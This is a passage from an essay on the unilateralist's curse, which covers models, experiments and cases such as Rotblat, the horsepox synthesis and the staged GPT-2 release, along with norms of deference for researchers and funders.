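Rational researchers do far better than those who simply follow their own signals, but they still do worse than one researcher deciding for everybody. Adding more researchers doesn't help. As the group grows without limit, the chance of publishing a bad discovery approaches 42% and the chance of withholding a good one approaches 19%, so the group is wrong about 31% of the time. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* suggests that Bostrom and colleagues were too optimistic when they said that sufficient rationality would lift the curse.

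The researchers can't combine what they know. Letting one researcher decide while the others stay silent is also an equilibrium. A second researcher with a favourable signal would affect the outcome only if the first one's signal was unfavourable, and then the two signals would cancel out. But researchers who can't communicate have no way to agree on who should decide.

When publishing a bad discovery is worse than withholding a good one, rational researchers publish fewer bad discoveries but withhold more good ones. Suppose it is twice as bad, so that researchers should publish a discovery only if it is more than two thirds likely to be good. In a very large group, rational researchers then publish about 18% of bad discoveries and withhold about 54% of good ones.

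Researchers who take the decisive case into account may still be right to publish something that is probably harmful, if withholding a good discovery is much more serious than publishing a harmful one. Suppose it is nine times as serious, so that a 10% chance of publication being good is enough to justify it. Three researchers whose signals are each right 60% of the time should then each publish if their signal is favourable, even though publication has only a 40% chance of being good in the decisive case.

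### What a vote adds

A majority vote does so well because it uses all 15 signals. The group is wrong only if at least eight members get misleading signals, which happens 1.7% of the time. A larger group would do even better, as Condorcet's theorem implies. Rational researchers who act alone never reach that accuracy, however many there are.

This requires the members to vote honestly and carefully. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* assumes that they care only about the group's decision, but people may also care about how their own vote affects them. For example, a committee member might worry about annoying a colleague by voting against that colleague's project. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* studies such personal payoffs. Under majority rule, a single vote often doesn't affect the outcome, so members may vote for whatever suits them and rely on others to get the decision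 right. A unanimity rule makes each member equally responsible for the decision, which can encourage them to share what they know honestly, although earlier theory and experiments had found unanimity to be a poor way to combine information. If members have personal reasons to prefer one answer, a vote on a risky project may work badly.

The gap between voting and acting alone also depends on how detailed each actor's information is. If signals are only favourable or unfavourable, a researcher can't distinguish strong evidence from weak. With numerical estimates, actors can do better by acting only when their estimate is unusually high. Suppose V is equally likely to be −1 or +1, and 15 actors with normal errors act only on estimates above 1.8. At least one of them acts in 3.8% of the cases where the action is harmful, and none acts in 2.8% of the cases where it is good. A single actor who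 acted whenever their own estimate was positive would be wrong 16% of the time.

The high threshold works because normally distributed errors are very rarely large. Somebody has to overestimate the harmful action's value by at least 2.8 standard deviations to take it. If each actor instead had even a 1% chance of a wild overestimate, perhaps because they had completely misunderstood the danger, a group of 15 would have a 14% chance of including someone who made one. This would hardly affect a majority vote, since a voter with a wild overestimate has no more influence than any other.

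The comparisons also assume that the actors' errors are independent. If the actors share a mistake, a vote or a higher threshold may not correct it.

### Experiments on juries and auctions

The rational correction is demanding, and people may not make it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites two studies that give some reason for optimism. In one, Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000) studied voting in experimental juries. When conviction requires a unanimous vote, any juror can block it, and a juror's vote decides the outcome only if all the others vote to convict. The post reports that individuals did respond to this, although the theory predicted the juries' overall decisions less well.

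In the other, Hendricks and colleagues (2003) studied federal auctions, and the post describes the firms' bidding as impressively rational. But firms that bid repeatedly have strong reasons to learn, because they spend their own money and later find out what their purchases were worth. A researcher deciding whether to publish a dangerous result may face the choice only once and never learn whether it was a mistake.

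People did worse in experiments by Charles Holt and Roger Sherman (1994), which *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares with several theories. A buyer made an offer for an object whose value only the seller knew. Buyers should have considered what a yes from the seller would imply about that value. Sellers accept a low offer only for an object worth little to them, so a buyer who thinks of the average object will misjudge the objects actually for sale.

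In the first version of the experiment, this mistake leads buyers to offer too much. The best offer was about 3, and the average offer was 3.78. In the second, it leads them to offer too little, because they overlook the more valuable objects that a higher offer would attract. The best offer was about 1, and the average was 0.74. In a third version, designed so that the mistake would make no difference, the best offer was 2 and the average was 2.03.

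The buyers offered too little when the mistake led in that direction, so recklessness alone doesn't explain their offers. Their offers were also slightly further from the best ones than the 3.56 and 0.81 predicted by a theory in which buyers completely ignore what acceptance reveals. If people make the same mistake in unilateralist situations, we should expect them to take too many actions when anyone can act and too few when anyone can block.

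### Direct tests of the curse

In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested the curse in eight experiments with 1,518 people. Some were economic games played by members of the public. In others, elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers, judges and AI researchers considered scenarios from their own fields. Any member of a group could make a risky event happen, and all members had the same goal but different information. Lewis and colleagues also mention a real case, the publication of the horsepox genome, which other researchers might have avoided publishing for fear of helping someone make a biological weapon.

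People usually made the event happen too often. Many acted when their own information made the event look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But people also disliked having sole responsibility for a bad outcome, so some declined to act when acting seemed desirable. This reluctance was usually weaker than the tendency to act too readily, but it reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

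One of the games, described in Baldava's 2025 computer simulation *Unilateralist*, shows how the right amount of caution changes with the size of the group. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group must open box B if at least one player chooses it, and otherwise opens box A. Each player gets a private hint that points to one of the boxes. The hint's strength is the probability that it is correct, which ranges from 51% to 100%. Players decide in advance how strong a hint for box B has to be before they will choose it.

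If all strengths are equally likely, a player who considers only their own hint should act on any hint for box B. Players who allow for the decisive case should act only if the hint's strength is at least about 67% in a group of two, 82% in a group of five and 92% in a group of 15. The size of the prize doesn't change these thresholds, because players lose as much by wrongly opening A as by wrongly opening B.

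In Baldava's approximation of the experimental data, players' average threshold is about 76% in a group of three with a prize of one cent, close to the best threshold of about 74%. A prize of one dollar raises the average by about 4 percentage points. But players hardly change their threshold as the group grows, so although they are careful enough in a small group, they are far too ready to act in a large one.

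If 15 players all use a threshold of 76% and the prize is in box A, somebody wrongly chooses box B about 59% of the time. With a threshold of 92%, this happens about 10% of the time, and the group misses a prize in box B about 7% of the time. Baldava built the simulation for a course and fitted simple formulas to the data, so these figures are only a rough guide to the players' behaviour. The simulation also assumes that thresholds vary widely between players, which makes the problem worse because the least cautious players are the most likely to decide for the group.

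Most of the evidence comes from imagined scenarios and games with small prizes. AI researchers might be more careful with a real discovery, or less careful if publishing it would advance their careers. Reluctance to take sole responsibility is also a poor substitute for reasoning about the case in which one's own choice decides the outcome. In the experiments, this reluctance helped most when few people could act, but the need for extra caution grows with the number who can.

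## How far the curse applies to the choice of research

The model of the unilateralist's curse describes a group in which any member can act alone, everyone's errors are independent and everyone wants the same thing. A field of research seldom fits it exactly. Some projects need several people's approval, and others can be done by only one or two teams. Researchers also make some of the same mistakes, and they don't always have the same goals.

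### Whether one actor is enough

A single team can publish a dangerous finding or cause an accident during a test. Capabilities spillover requires others to adopt the team's method, but companies will readily do so if it improves their products.

A mistaken safety claim gives false assurance only if a developer believes it, so one mistaken researcher isn't enough. But developers can choose whom to believe. If five independent evaluators each had a 40% chance of passing a dangerous model, there would be a 92% chance that at least one passed it, and a developer eager to release the model could rely on that evaluator.

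Many projects also need money from a funder and, later, approval from a journal, but these checks give much less protection when researchers can keep asking until somebody agrees. Suppose publishing a finding has a value of −1, and the researcher, one funder and one journal each have a 16% chance of wrongly approving it, like a single actor in the model. If their errors are independent, all three approve only 0.4% of the time. If the researcher can try five funders and three journals, the figure rises to 3.7%.

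A team that wrongly starts a project can still stop before it publishes the results. If each of ten teams makes a second, independent estimate before publishing, the chance that at least one publishes the harmful finding falls from 82% to 22.5%. In practice the second estimate is rarely independent, because the same people make both. Still, the curse is usually milder when researchers choose what to study than when they choose what to publish. The main exceptions are experiments that can do damage while they run, as the cyber tests of 2026 did.

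### How many people could act

The curse depends on how many people could do the particular project, which may be far fewer than work in the field. If only one team can act, there is no curse, though that team can still be wrong. Only Anthropic could let METR study the pace of Anthropic's research, but anyone with a downloaded model and enough skill could have looked for the direction that controls its refusals.

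Counting only the people who are able to act today can be misleading. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to act only because they once judged the action a bad idea and never developed the means. Imagine that 100 researchers consider a new line of work whose true value is −1. About 16 of them overestimate its value enough to take it up. Five years later, those 16 are the only experts on the subject. Anyone who consults only the experts will find them agreed that the work is worthwhile, although 84 of the original 100 judged it harmful.

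The number of groups able to use a method also grows as costs fall. A laboratory that describes a method no one else can yet afford to use should therefore consider who will be able to afford it in a few years.

### Errors that researchers share

Researchers who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues probably make some of the same mistakes. The table shows how this affects ten actors considering an action with a value of −1. At a correlation of 0.5, half of the variance in each actor's error comes from a source they all share.

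| Correlation between errors | At least one of the ten acts | Average of the ten estimates is wrongly positive | Number of independent estimates that would be as informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 9% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 1 |

The last two columns follow from the variance of an average. If N estimates each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average has a variance of:

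(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

For ten estimates with a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.55, about the same as for two independent estimates.

Shared errors weaken the curse, because people who all make the same mistake behave like a single actor, but shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence. If ten researchers think a project is safe and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two researchers whose errors are independent. Likewise, a team that learns that nine others kept quiet about a finding should give their silence less weight if all nine took their view from the same essay.

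The table assumes that the errors average out to zero. If everyone overlooks the same harm, and this raises every estimate by one unit, a group with fully shared errors takes the harmful action half the time. One person deciding alone would take it just as often, so the number of actors isn't the problem in that case.

### Different values and private gains

In the model, people disagree only about facts. But two researchers can expect the same consequences and value them differently, for example because one cares more about open science and the other about preventing a catastrophe.

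A researcher who finds that nine others have held back should ask whether they knew something the researcher doesn't or just have different values. If they care less about openness, their restraint isn't evidence that the researcher has misjudged the consequences. In that case, the person most willing to go ahead will still decide for everyone, and better estimates of the consequences won't prevent this, because nobody has made an error.

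Private gains make the curse worse. Scientists win honours and prizes for being first, as Bostrom and colleagues note, and companies hope for profit. Suppose each actor would gain the equivalent of half a unit from going ahead, and so acts on any estimate above −0.5. If the action's value to the world is −1, the chance that a single actor takes it rises from 16% to 31%. For a group of ten, it rises from 82% to 97.5%. Thinking about the decisive case removes only part of this excess, because it corrects actors' beliefs about the action but doesn't reduce their private incentive to take it.

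### Whether someone else would do it anyway

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument that someone else would soon have published the same thing, but the argument's strength depends on how likely that is. If ten teams could publish and each has a 16% chance of wrongly doing so, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the other nine will. A team that holds back therefore only delays the harm in 79% of cases and prevents it in the other 21%.

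Even a delay can be valuable. Suppose a finding does one unit of harm each month from its publication until a defence is ready, 24 months from now. If another team would publish in six months, holding back prevents 6 of the 24 units, but also gives up six months of the finding's benefits. The other team's plans reduce both the harm and the good at stake in the decision, so if the harm was larger to begin with, it will usually still be larger. The likelihood that someone else will act is therefore a reason to worry less about the decision, but seldom a reason to go ahead.

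The chance that another team would publish anyway can be a reason to publish when the harm depends on who does it. Suppose a careful team would do 5 units of harm by publishing, and a careless team would do 12. If publishing first would stop the careless team from publishing, the careful team reduces the expected harm by going first whenever the chance that the careless team would otherwise publish is above 5/12, or about 42%. However, a careless team may also believe that it is the careful one.

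*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models an AI race in which developers hold a similar belief. Two developers compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the mental work that people can. The first to deploy it takes nearly the whole prize, but if the system is unsafe, both suffer the same catastrophe. Each developer assumes that if it waits, its rival will deploy with the same chance of catastrophe. The expected loss is then the same whether it deploys or waits, so even an enormous catastrophe deters neither developer from deploying.

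If a developer also believes that its own system is safer than its rival's, its reason to go first grows by:

D × (π₁ − π₂)

Here D is the harm the catastrophe would do, and π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities that the developer's own system and the rival's would be safe. If D is 1,000 units and the developer puts these probabilities at 90% and 80%, going first is worth an extra 100 units. This extra value grows with D, so the developers who fear a catastrophe most are the keenest to be first. If both developers believe their own system is the safer one, at least one of them is wrong.

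Tan calls this the unilateralist's curse, but it is a different mechanism. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, the action has the same value whoever takes it, and it may never happen if each actor is more careful. In Tan's model, a developer that holds back lets its rival go first. Doubting one's own estimate of the technology's value doesn't remove the incentive to go first, so Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment and giving the loser a share of the prize.

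### Funders

When several funders reject a proposal and one accepts it, the most optimistic funder has decided for all of them. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a grant-maker at the Long-Term Future Fund, describes how this happens. The fund supports work on risks to humanity's future, including AI safety.

One application to the fund had endorsements and used the right terms, but the grant-makers couldn't tell how the work differed from ordinary capabilities research. The grant-makers learned that another funder had turned down a different applicant because of serious doubts about the project leader's competence, in a field where mistakes could be very harmful. Other funders or private donors later paid for many of the rejected projects described in the post. Some donors said they had backed a project because they were sure the fund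 would approve it and they could pay sooner, though in several of these cases the fund had already rejected it.

Funders often don't share their reasons for rejecting a proposal. They may have confidential information about the applicant, or worry that publishing rejections would discourage good people from applying or lead others to copy a highly subjective judgment. As a result, a new funder often doesn't know whether anyone else has considered a proposal, let alone why they rejected it.

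Funders' reasons for rejecting a project matter more than how many of them reject it. Suppose good and bad projects are equally common, and each funder independently judges a project correctly 75% of the time. If one funder likes a project and four reject it, it has only a 3.6% chance of being good. But if the four were short of money and would have rejected 60% of bad projects and 50% of good ones, the chance is 59%. According to the post, the fund rejects projects mainly because the expected results don't justify the cost, so a rejection is usually weak evidence that a project is dangerous.

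The grant-maker also describes a mistake in the other direction. The fund was still looking into minor concerns about an applicant when another funder paid for the project, apparently without the same checks. As far as the grant-maker could later tell, none of the concerns were justified.

A reply on behalf of Manifund, a funding platform, argued that missing a great project may matter more than funding a few bad ones. In its example, one of 100 projects does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing. Funding them all does 600 units of net good. Screening that stopped 80% of the harmful projects and 40% of the very good ones would lower this to 520 on average. In a contrasting example, two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each. Funding them all does 1,000 units of net harm, whereas the same screening would produce 600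 units of net good on average.

The reply guessed that real projects are more like those in the first case, but gave no data on harmful ones.

Having fewer funders would weaken the curse but give applicants fewer chances to correct a mistaken rejection. Funders who coordinate closely may also be more likely to make the same errors. A comment in *Issues with centralised grantmaking* says that the harmful projects that many separate funders let through have to be weighed against the good ones that a central funder would miss, and that it isn't obvious which loss is larger.

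### The chain reaction in 1939

In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat found that splitting uranium nuclei releases more neutrons than it uses up. The extra neutrons could split more nuclei, and a fast enough chain reaction would cause an explosion of unprecedented power. Rotblat (1985) recalled that his first reflex was to put the idea out of his mind. He added that many scientists in other countries had the same idea but did not necessarily react as he did.

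He first confided in a colleague in Warsaw, according to the CERN Courier. In November 1939, fearing that Germany might build a bomb, he raised the idea with the physicist James Chadwick in Britain. Three days later, Chadwick told him they would go ahead with the research, according to *Joseph Rotblat*, a history from the US Department of Energy's OSTI.

Bostrom and colleagues offer this as a possible example of the curse, saying that Rotblat unilaterally triggered the British bomb project. Any one of many physicists could have raised the idea, but if many had thought of it, someone else might have raised it soon afterwards. Rotblat also acted because he feared that a rival would get there first, which is closer to Tan's race than to a disagreement about the value of one shared action. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United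 States would use the bomb offensively. So he did misjudge the situation, but his colleagues may not have judged it any better at the time.

The decision to publish the neutron measurements fits the model more closely. OSTI's *Leo Szilard* describes how three teams confirmed the result in March 1939. Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi led separate teams at Columbia University, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie led the third in France. Szilard wanted to keep the result secret, but Fermi wanted to publish it. Szilard also urged Joliot-Curie to wait, but Joliot-Curie refused, and the attempt at secrecy largely failed.

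In 1939, one refusal was enough to defeat the attempt at secrecy, even in a group of three. Such efforts don't always fail, since American biologists jointly paused one kind of genetic research in 1974. The 1939 case also doesn't show that publication was a mistake, because secrecy might have slowed the German bomb project, the Allied one or both. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge Rotblat's decision.

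### The synthesis of horsepox

In 2016 David Evans's team at the University of Alberta assembled the horsepox virus from pieces of DNA bought by mail order. Tonix, a pharmaceutical company in New York, paid for the work, with the long-term aim of developing a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox doesn't cause disease in people, but the same method could recreate the virus that causes smallpox, which a worldwide campaign eradicated about 40 years ago.

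Lentzos (2018) explains in *How do we control dangerous biological research?* how the project avoided an early safety review. The American rules on dangerous research didn't list horsepox and applied only to government-funded work. Two leading journals rejected the horsepox paper before *PLOS One* published it in January 2018.

Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. In a passage that Lentzos quotes, he imagines 100 well-meaning scientists who each decide independently whether to make the virus. If each has a 1% chance of wrongly going ahead, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. To keep that chance to 5%, each scientist could wrongly go ahead only about once in 2,000 such decisions.

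The unilateralist's curse explains well why the rules shouldn't leave such decisions to individual scientists. It is harder to say whether the curse explains why Evans's team made the virus, because we would need to know how many other teams had considered making it and decided not to. If there were none, Evans's team may have made an ordinary misjudgment, or no mistake at all.

The participants also differed from the altruists in the model, since a company hoped to sell the vaccine. In *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, Koblentz found that the claimed benefits had a weak scientific foundation and the business case was even weaker. If that is right, the company's optimism may have mattered more than the number of scientists who could have done the work.

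A *PLOS* committee on dangerous research, rather than one person, made the final decision. It reviewed the paper and concluded that the benefits of publishing it outweighed the risks. Several experts later disagreed. If they were right, the committee made the same mistake as the researchers, although it received the paper only after two other journals had turned it down. Those rejections may have had nothing to do with safety, since journals reject papers for many reasons. Refusing the paper could also have protected only the details, because Evans had described the experiment at a World Health Organization meeting in November 2016 and the journal *Science* had reported on it in July 2017.

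Experts also disagree about how much harm the publication could do. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall concluded in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that making viruses of this family would remain technically difficult even after publication, which limits misuse by some kinds of attacker. In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had made vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz (2020) remarked in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that nobody seemed to take note. People may have decided that the danger was small or become used to it.

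### GPT-2

When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news or impersonate others. It then released the rest over nine months, from smallest to largest, which gave it time to study the risks and other people time to prepare. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that others decided for themselves whether to release similar models. Hugging Face kept some of its models private, while the software company Salesforce released one along with an analysis of its social effects.

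Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, tried to copy the largest version. He spent about 200 hours on it, used free computing from Google, and paid €600 to €800 for other computing services. He announced that he would release his model on 1 July and asked readers to persuade him not to. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post that collects the main documents, he talked with OpenAI's researchers for an hour and remained unconvinced, but decided to withhold the model after speaking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. He had come to think that researchers should get used to respecting one another's safety concerns before somebody built something truly dangerous.

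The post presents this as a way to avoid the curse, and it does show that consultation can stop someone from acting alone. But Leahy withheld GPT-2 for the sake of a norm he wanted the field to adopt, not because he concluded that he had overestimated the value of releasing it. He still stood by most of his original arguments, and he said that many of the people who responded, perhaps a majority, fully supported him. If he had followed a vote among them, he might have released the model.

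His model was also weaker than he had thought, so he had less to give up. In an *Addendum*, he reported that it scored 43.8 on a standard test of predicting text, where lower is better, compared with 18.7 for OpenAI's. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had released, though he thought it might save someone else some computing. A comment on the forum post called his decision "purely symbolic".

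Two master's students at Brown University made the opposite choice and released their copy of GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how the pair built it with about $50,000 worth of computing, despite having no experience with language models. They had tried several times to reach OpenAI's researchers with technical questions, without success. They argued for releasing it because many other people could also build a copy, and because such models were the best tool for detecting the text they generate.

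OpenAI released its own largest version in November. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* acknowledges that others had released even larger models by then. Even if Leahy's copy had been as good as the original, withholding it would have delayed public access to such a model by about four months at most.

The GPT-2 case meets several conditions of the unilateralist's curse model. More than one team could act, one release was enough to make the technology public, and people who wanted to do good disagreed about whether to release it. But it isn't clear that the release was harmful. Solaiman and colleagues found minimal evidence of misuse. People on public forums who discussed misusing GPT-2 seemed to lack the skill to do much with it, although OpenAI couldn't observe governments or sophisticated criminals. If the release did more good than harm, the Brown students brought a good result sooner.

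OpenAI may also have been right about the danger but wrong about when it would arrive. In an essay discussed in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), Jack Clark, who had worked on the release, looks back on the decision and argues that people can correctly foresee what will happen and still misjudge the timing. Willison adds that training a model of this kind now costs about $20. At that price almost anyone can train one, so one laboratory's restraint achieves very little.

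Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, which argued instead for release. Its *Why Release a Large Language Model* says that many well-funded organisations were already acquiring such models. It also predicts that the most dangerous 1% of users will cause more than 99% of the damage, and says that trying to keep the technology from them is futile. This argument is stronger than the claim that someone else will release a model eventually, because it concerns people who already have one. But it works only if the most dangerous users can build or obtain a model for themselves. A group with bad intentions and little money or skill would still depend on what other people chose to release.

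## Deference and caution: norms, institutions and objections

Connor Leahy withheld his copy of GPT-2 because of other people's concerns, though he still believed most of his arguments for releasing it. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this kind of restraint as one way to follow their principle of conformity.

The principle applies to people who want to serve the common good and could each take or block an action alone. They should become less likely to do so, enough that the curse no longer makes the group act too often or too rarely. How much restraint they need depends on the group. The only person able to act needs none, but a member of a large group may need a great deal.

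### Three ways to conform

People can start by sharing what they know. Two scientists who disagree about publishing a discovery may agree once both have seen evidence that a vaccine is close. But talking takes time, and people who could all take the same action may not know about one another. Sharing information may also be the action in dispute, since asking fifty strangers whether a discovery is too dangerous to reveal would reveal it. And people often still disagree after hearing the same facts.

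Another way is to correct one's own estimate. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs must reach the same conclusion if they all know each other's conclusions, know that the others know them, and so on. Such a group would have only one estimate, so the curse would not arise. Real people start from different beliefs and are less rational. They can still allow for the decisive case, in which nobody else acts, but few can do the full calculation.

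People can also defer in action while keeping their own belief, which Bostrom and colleagues summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought". Any rule that gives the decision to the whole group or to one member will remove the curse, even a rule that the tallest person decides. In a group of five, that rule would cut the chance that the group takes an action worth −1 from 58% to 16%. But it gives no protection if the tallest person has poor judgment, and few groups would accept it. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest three norms that are more practical.

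The easiest norm to adopt is to follow existing laws and customs wherever these would remove the curse. For example, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information after two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought could help in making biological weapons. Bostrom and colleagues think this may have helped. But *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites a 2012 survey of 127 life-science journals, none of which reported ever refusing a paper on these grounds. Screening may have led some authors to remove details, but it seems to have blocked very few papers.

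National laws also fail when any one country can act alone. If twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere and nineteen banned it, the twentieth could still do it.

Where no suitable institution exists, those able to act can hold a majority vote, accept the result and encourage others to accept it. If they can't hold a vote, each person can imagine one and act only if they think most of the others would favour acting. This needs no communication, but people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, so an imagined vote may remove only part of the curse.

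### Who gets a vote

Limiting the vote to people who could take the action makes the voters fairly easy to identify, but it can leave out nearly everyone the action affects. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case where two of the three people who could act are in favour, but almost all of the millions who would bear the consequences are against. A vote of the three would approve the action. Such a vote would also exclude people who never acquired the means to act because they had already judged the action harmful.

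There are also reasons to exclude some parties from a vote. If five countries plan to vote on cooling the planet and one intends to go ahead whatever the result, that country would influence the others' decisions without giving up any of its own freedom. Excluding it seems fairer and gives countries a reason to commit to the result. Bostrom and colleagues leave the question open.

The outcome of a vote can depend on who votes. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it, arguing that secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons. A vote among the governments and the magazine would presumably have gone four to one against publication. A public vote might have gone the other way, but the voters could hardly have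 judged the danger without learning some of the secret.

### Ellsberg and the historical record

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so he would have kept quiet if he had followed the result of an imagined vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that this looks like the wrong result, and that history might not have gone better if everyone had followed their principle, since dissenters started much of what people now regard as progress.

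They reply that people may remember the dissenters who turned out to be right and forget those who did harm. They also suggest that Ellsberg could have imagined a larger vote that included people outside the government. The second reply is weak, because someone who can choose the voters can justify almost anything.

A comment on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post by David Hornbein, gives the better reply that many of the officials who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed, so their silence wasn't an impartial judgment about the common good. The principle is meant for people who share a goal and disagree about how to achieve it. This reply defends the principle but narrows its scope, since researchers at competing AI companies may not share a goal either.

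Hornbein argues that acting alone does far more good than harm in most areas. His examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a missile warning as a false alarm in 1983. He thinks that altruists acting alone are at most a minor danger even in areas such as weapons technology, because people there already understand the risks. On this view, anyone who wants to stop a project should point to a specific harm rather than appeal to the curse.

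Tubman's opponents wanted slavery to continue, so we can learn little from her case about disagreements between altruists. Another of Hornbein's examples, the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis, is more relevant. In 1847 he found that infections fell sharply when doctors washed their hands, but his colleagues eventually rejected the practice. If he had been wrong, the doctors could have stopped washing their hands. Deferring to colleagues makes little sense when an experiment is easy to run and reverse, but Semmelweis's success is a poor guide to irreversible decisions.

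Other commenters on the post say that technology increasingly allows one person to cause irreversible harm to the whole world, so past experience may be a poor guide. One reader answered that people in every age could have said the same. That is a fair warning against assuming the worst about each new technology, but a good record with reversible inventions is still weak evidence about how an irreversible one will turn out.

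Hornbein is right to ask for specific harms. The curse is a reason for researchers to be less confident in their own estimate, but it isn't evidence that a particular project is dangerous. If the only objection to a project is that somebody is doing it alone, there is no reason to stop.

### Whether people already conform enough

Hornbein adds that people already face strong pressure to conform, for example from loyalty to friends and the risk of losing funding or promotion. The blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* raises the possibility that the instinct to conform already corrects for the curse, in which case a further principle would make people too cautious.

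The loss from too much caution can be large. Suppose social pressure has already brought four actors to a threshold of 1, the best in the earlier model. At that threshold, they miss an action worth +1 only 6.3% of the time. If they follow the principle by raising their threshold to 2, they miss it half the time, but the chance that at least one of them takes an action worth −1 falls from 8.8% to 0.5%.

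Bostrom and colleagues accept that the principle would do harm in a group that is already too timid. But they suspect that modern science has little bias against acting alone, because it rewards people for being original and first. Experiments by Lewis and colleagues partly support this suspicion, since people usually acted too often even though they were reluctant to take sole responsibility. AI researchers may be too conformist in choosing topics and too bold in publishing their findings, in which case the principle should apply only to publishing.

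### How much power objectors should have

A researcher who abandons a project whenever anyone objects gives every colleague a veto, so the most pessimistic colleague decides whether it continues. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, makes this point about people who try to stop others from acting.

The principle of conformity already covers this case because, under it, people should be less willing to block an action alone as well as less willing to take one alone. A lone objector should therefore ask why nobody else objects. People usually cite the curse to stop something, so they may forget that it applies to them too.

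A group can also limit vetoes without abolishing them. *The Superiority of Majority Rules with Veto Power* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) shows mathematically that when a group wants a decision to have no determined opponents, a majority vote combined with a veto does better than the unanimity rules that groups commonly use. One advantage is that members with mild doubts can vote against a proposal without vetoing it.

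Suppose five people vote on an action, and any of them can veto it if they estimate its value at less than −2. With the errors used in the earlier model, an action worth −1 goes ahead 2% of the time, and an action worth +1 is rejected 4% of the time. The rule works only if people save their vetoes for serious harm. If they vetoed whenever they expected a negative result, the action worth +1 would be rejected 58% of the time.

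### Where existing safeguards are enough

In his 2016 reply, Armstrong agrees with Bostrom and colleagues' argument but thinks society already deals with the curse in many areas. Suppose a researcher searching for malaria drugs by computer finds a promising molecule that may have side effects. Armstrong says the researcher should almost certainly send it on for testing, even though many competing researchers could make the same choice and the curse might seem to count against it. His reason is that the later stages of drug development exist to find side effects. Similarly, most entrepreneurs are too optimistic about their own companies, but society benefits when many people try.

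He thinks the curse matters most for improbable disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. His example of poor regulation is leaded petrol, whose harm governments in the 1920s had little ability to detect or control. Improbable disasters are a problem partly because data about them is scarce. People have to rely on models, and different models produce very different estimates. If the errors in people's estimates are twice as large, the chance that at least one of five actors takes an action worth −1 rises from 58% to 84%.

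Armstrong placed future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three categories. Researchers can apply his argument by asking who would catch the mistake if they were wrong. That person has to be looking for that particular harm. Armstrong notes that researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities. Those checks had developed for ordinary research, not for a small chance of a pandemic.

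### Deferring about harm without deferring about research taste

Research taste is a researcher's sense of which questions are worth asking and which methods are likely to work. If researchers in a field set aside their own taste whenever colleagues disagreed, they would soon all be working on the same few ideas.

Deferring about an action doesn't require this. 80,000 Hours distinguishes people's "impressions", meaning what seems right to them, from their "all-considered view", which also takes account of what others believe. It advises people to develop and share their own impressions, but to base high-stakes actions on their all-considered view. A comment on Hornbein's post gives similar advice.

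Independent thinking also makes a group's judgment more reliable. Suppose good and bad projects are equally common and each of two researchers judges correctly 75% of the time. If both approve a project independently, it has a 90% chance of being good. If one has adopted the other's opinion, the chance is only 75%. A norm that made everyone believe what the majority believes would therefore make the majority's view less reliable.

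Judging whether research is dangerous also takes different knowledge from judging whether it is promising. An interpretability researcher may be the best judge of whether a method will explain a neural network, but know little about how criminals could use the results. So the researcher can reasonably ignore colleagues who find the method unpromising, since being wrong would mainly waste the researcher's own time, but still listen to a security expert who finds it dangerous.

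The separation isn't complete, because people develop taste by carrying out projects and seeing what happens. Researchers who abandon every disputed project therefore lose some chances to learn. They can keep most of those chances by doing the early, reversible stages of a project and deferring only when they reach a dangerous step, unless the first experiment is already dangerous.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

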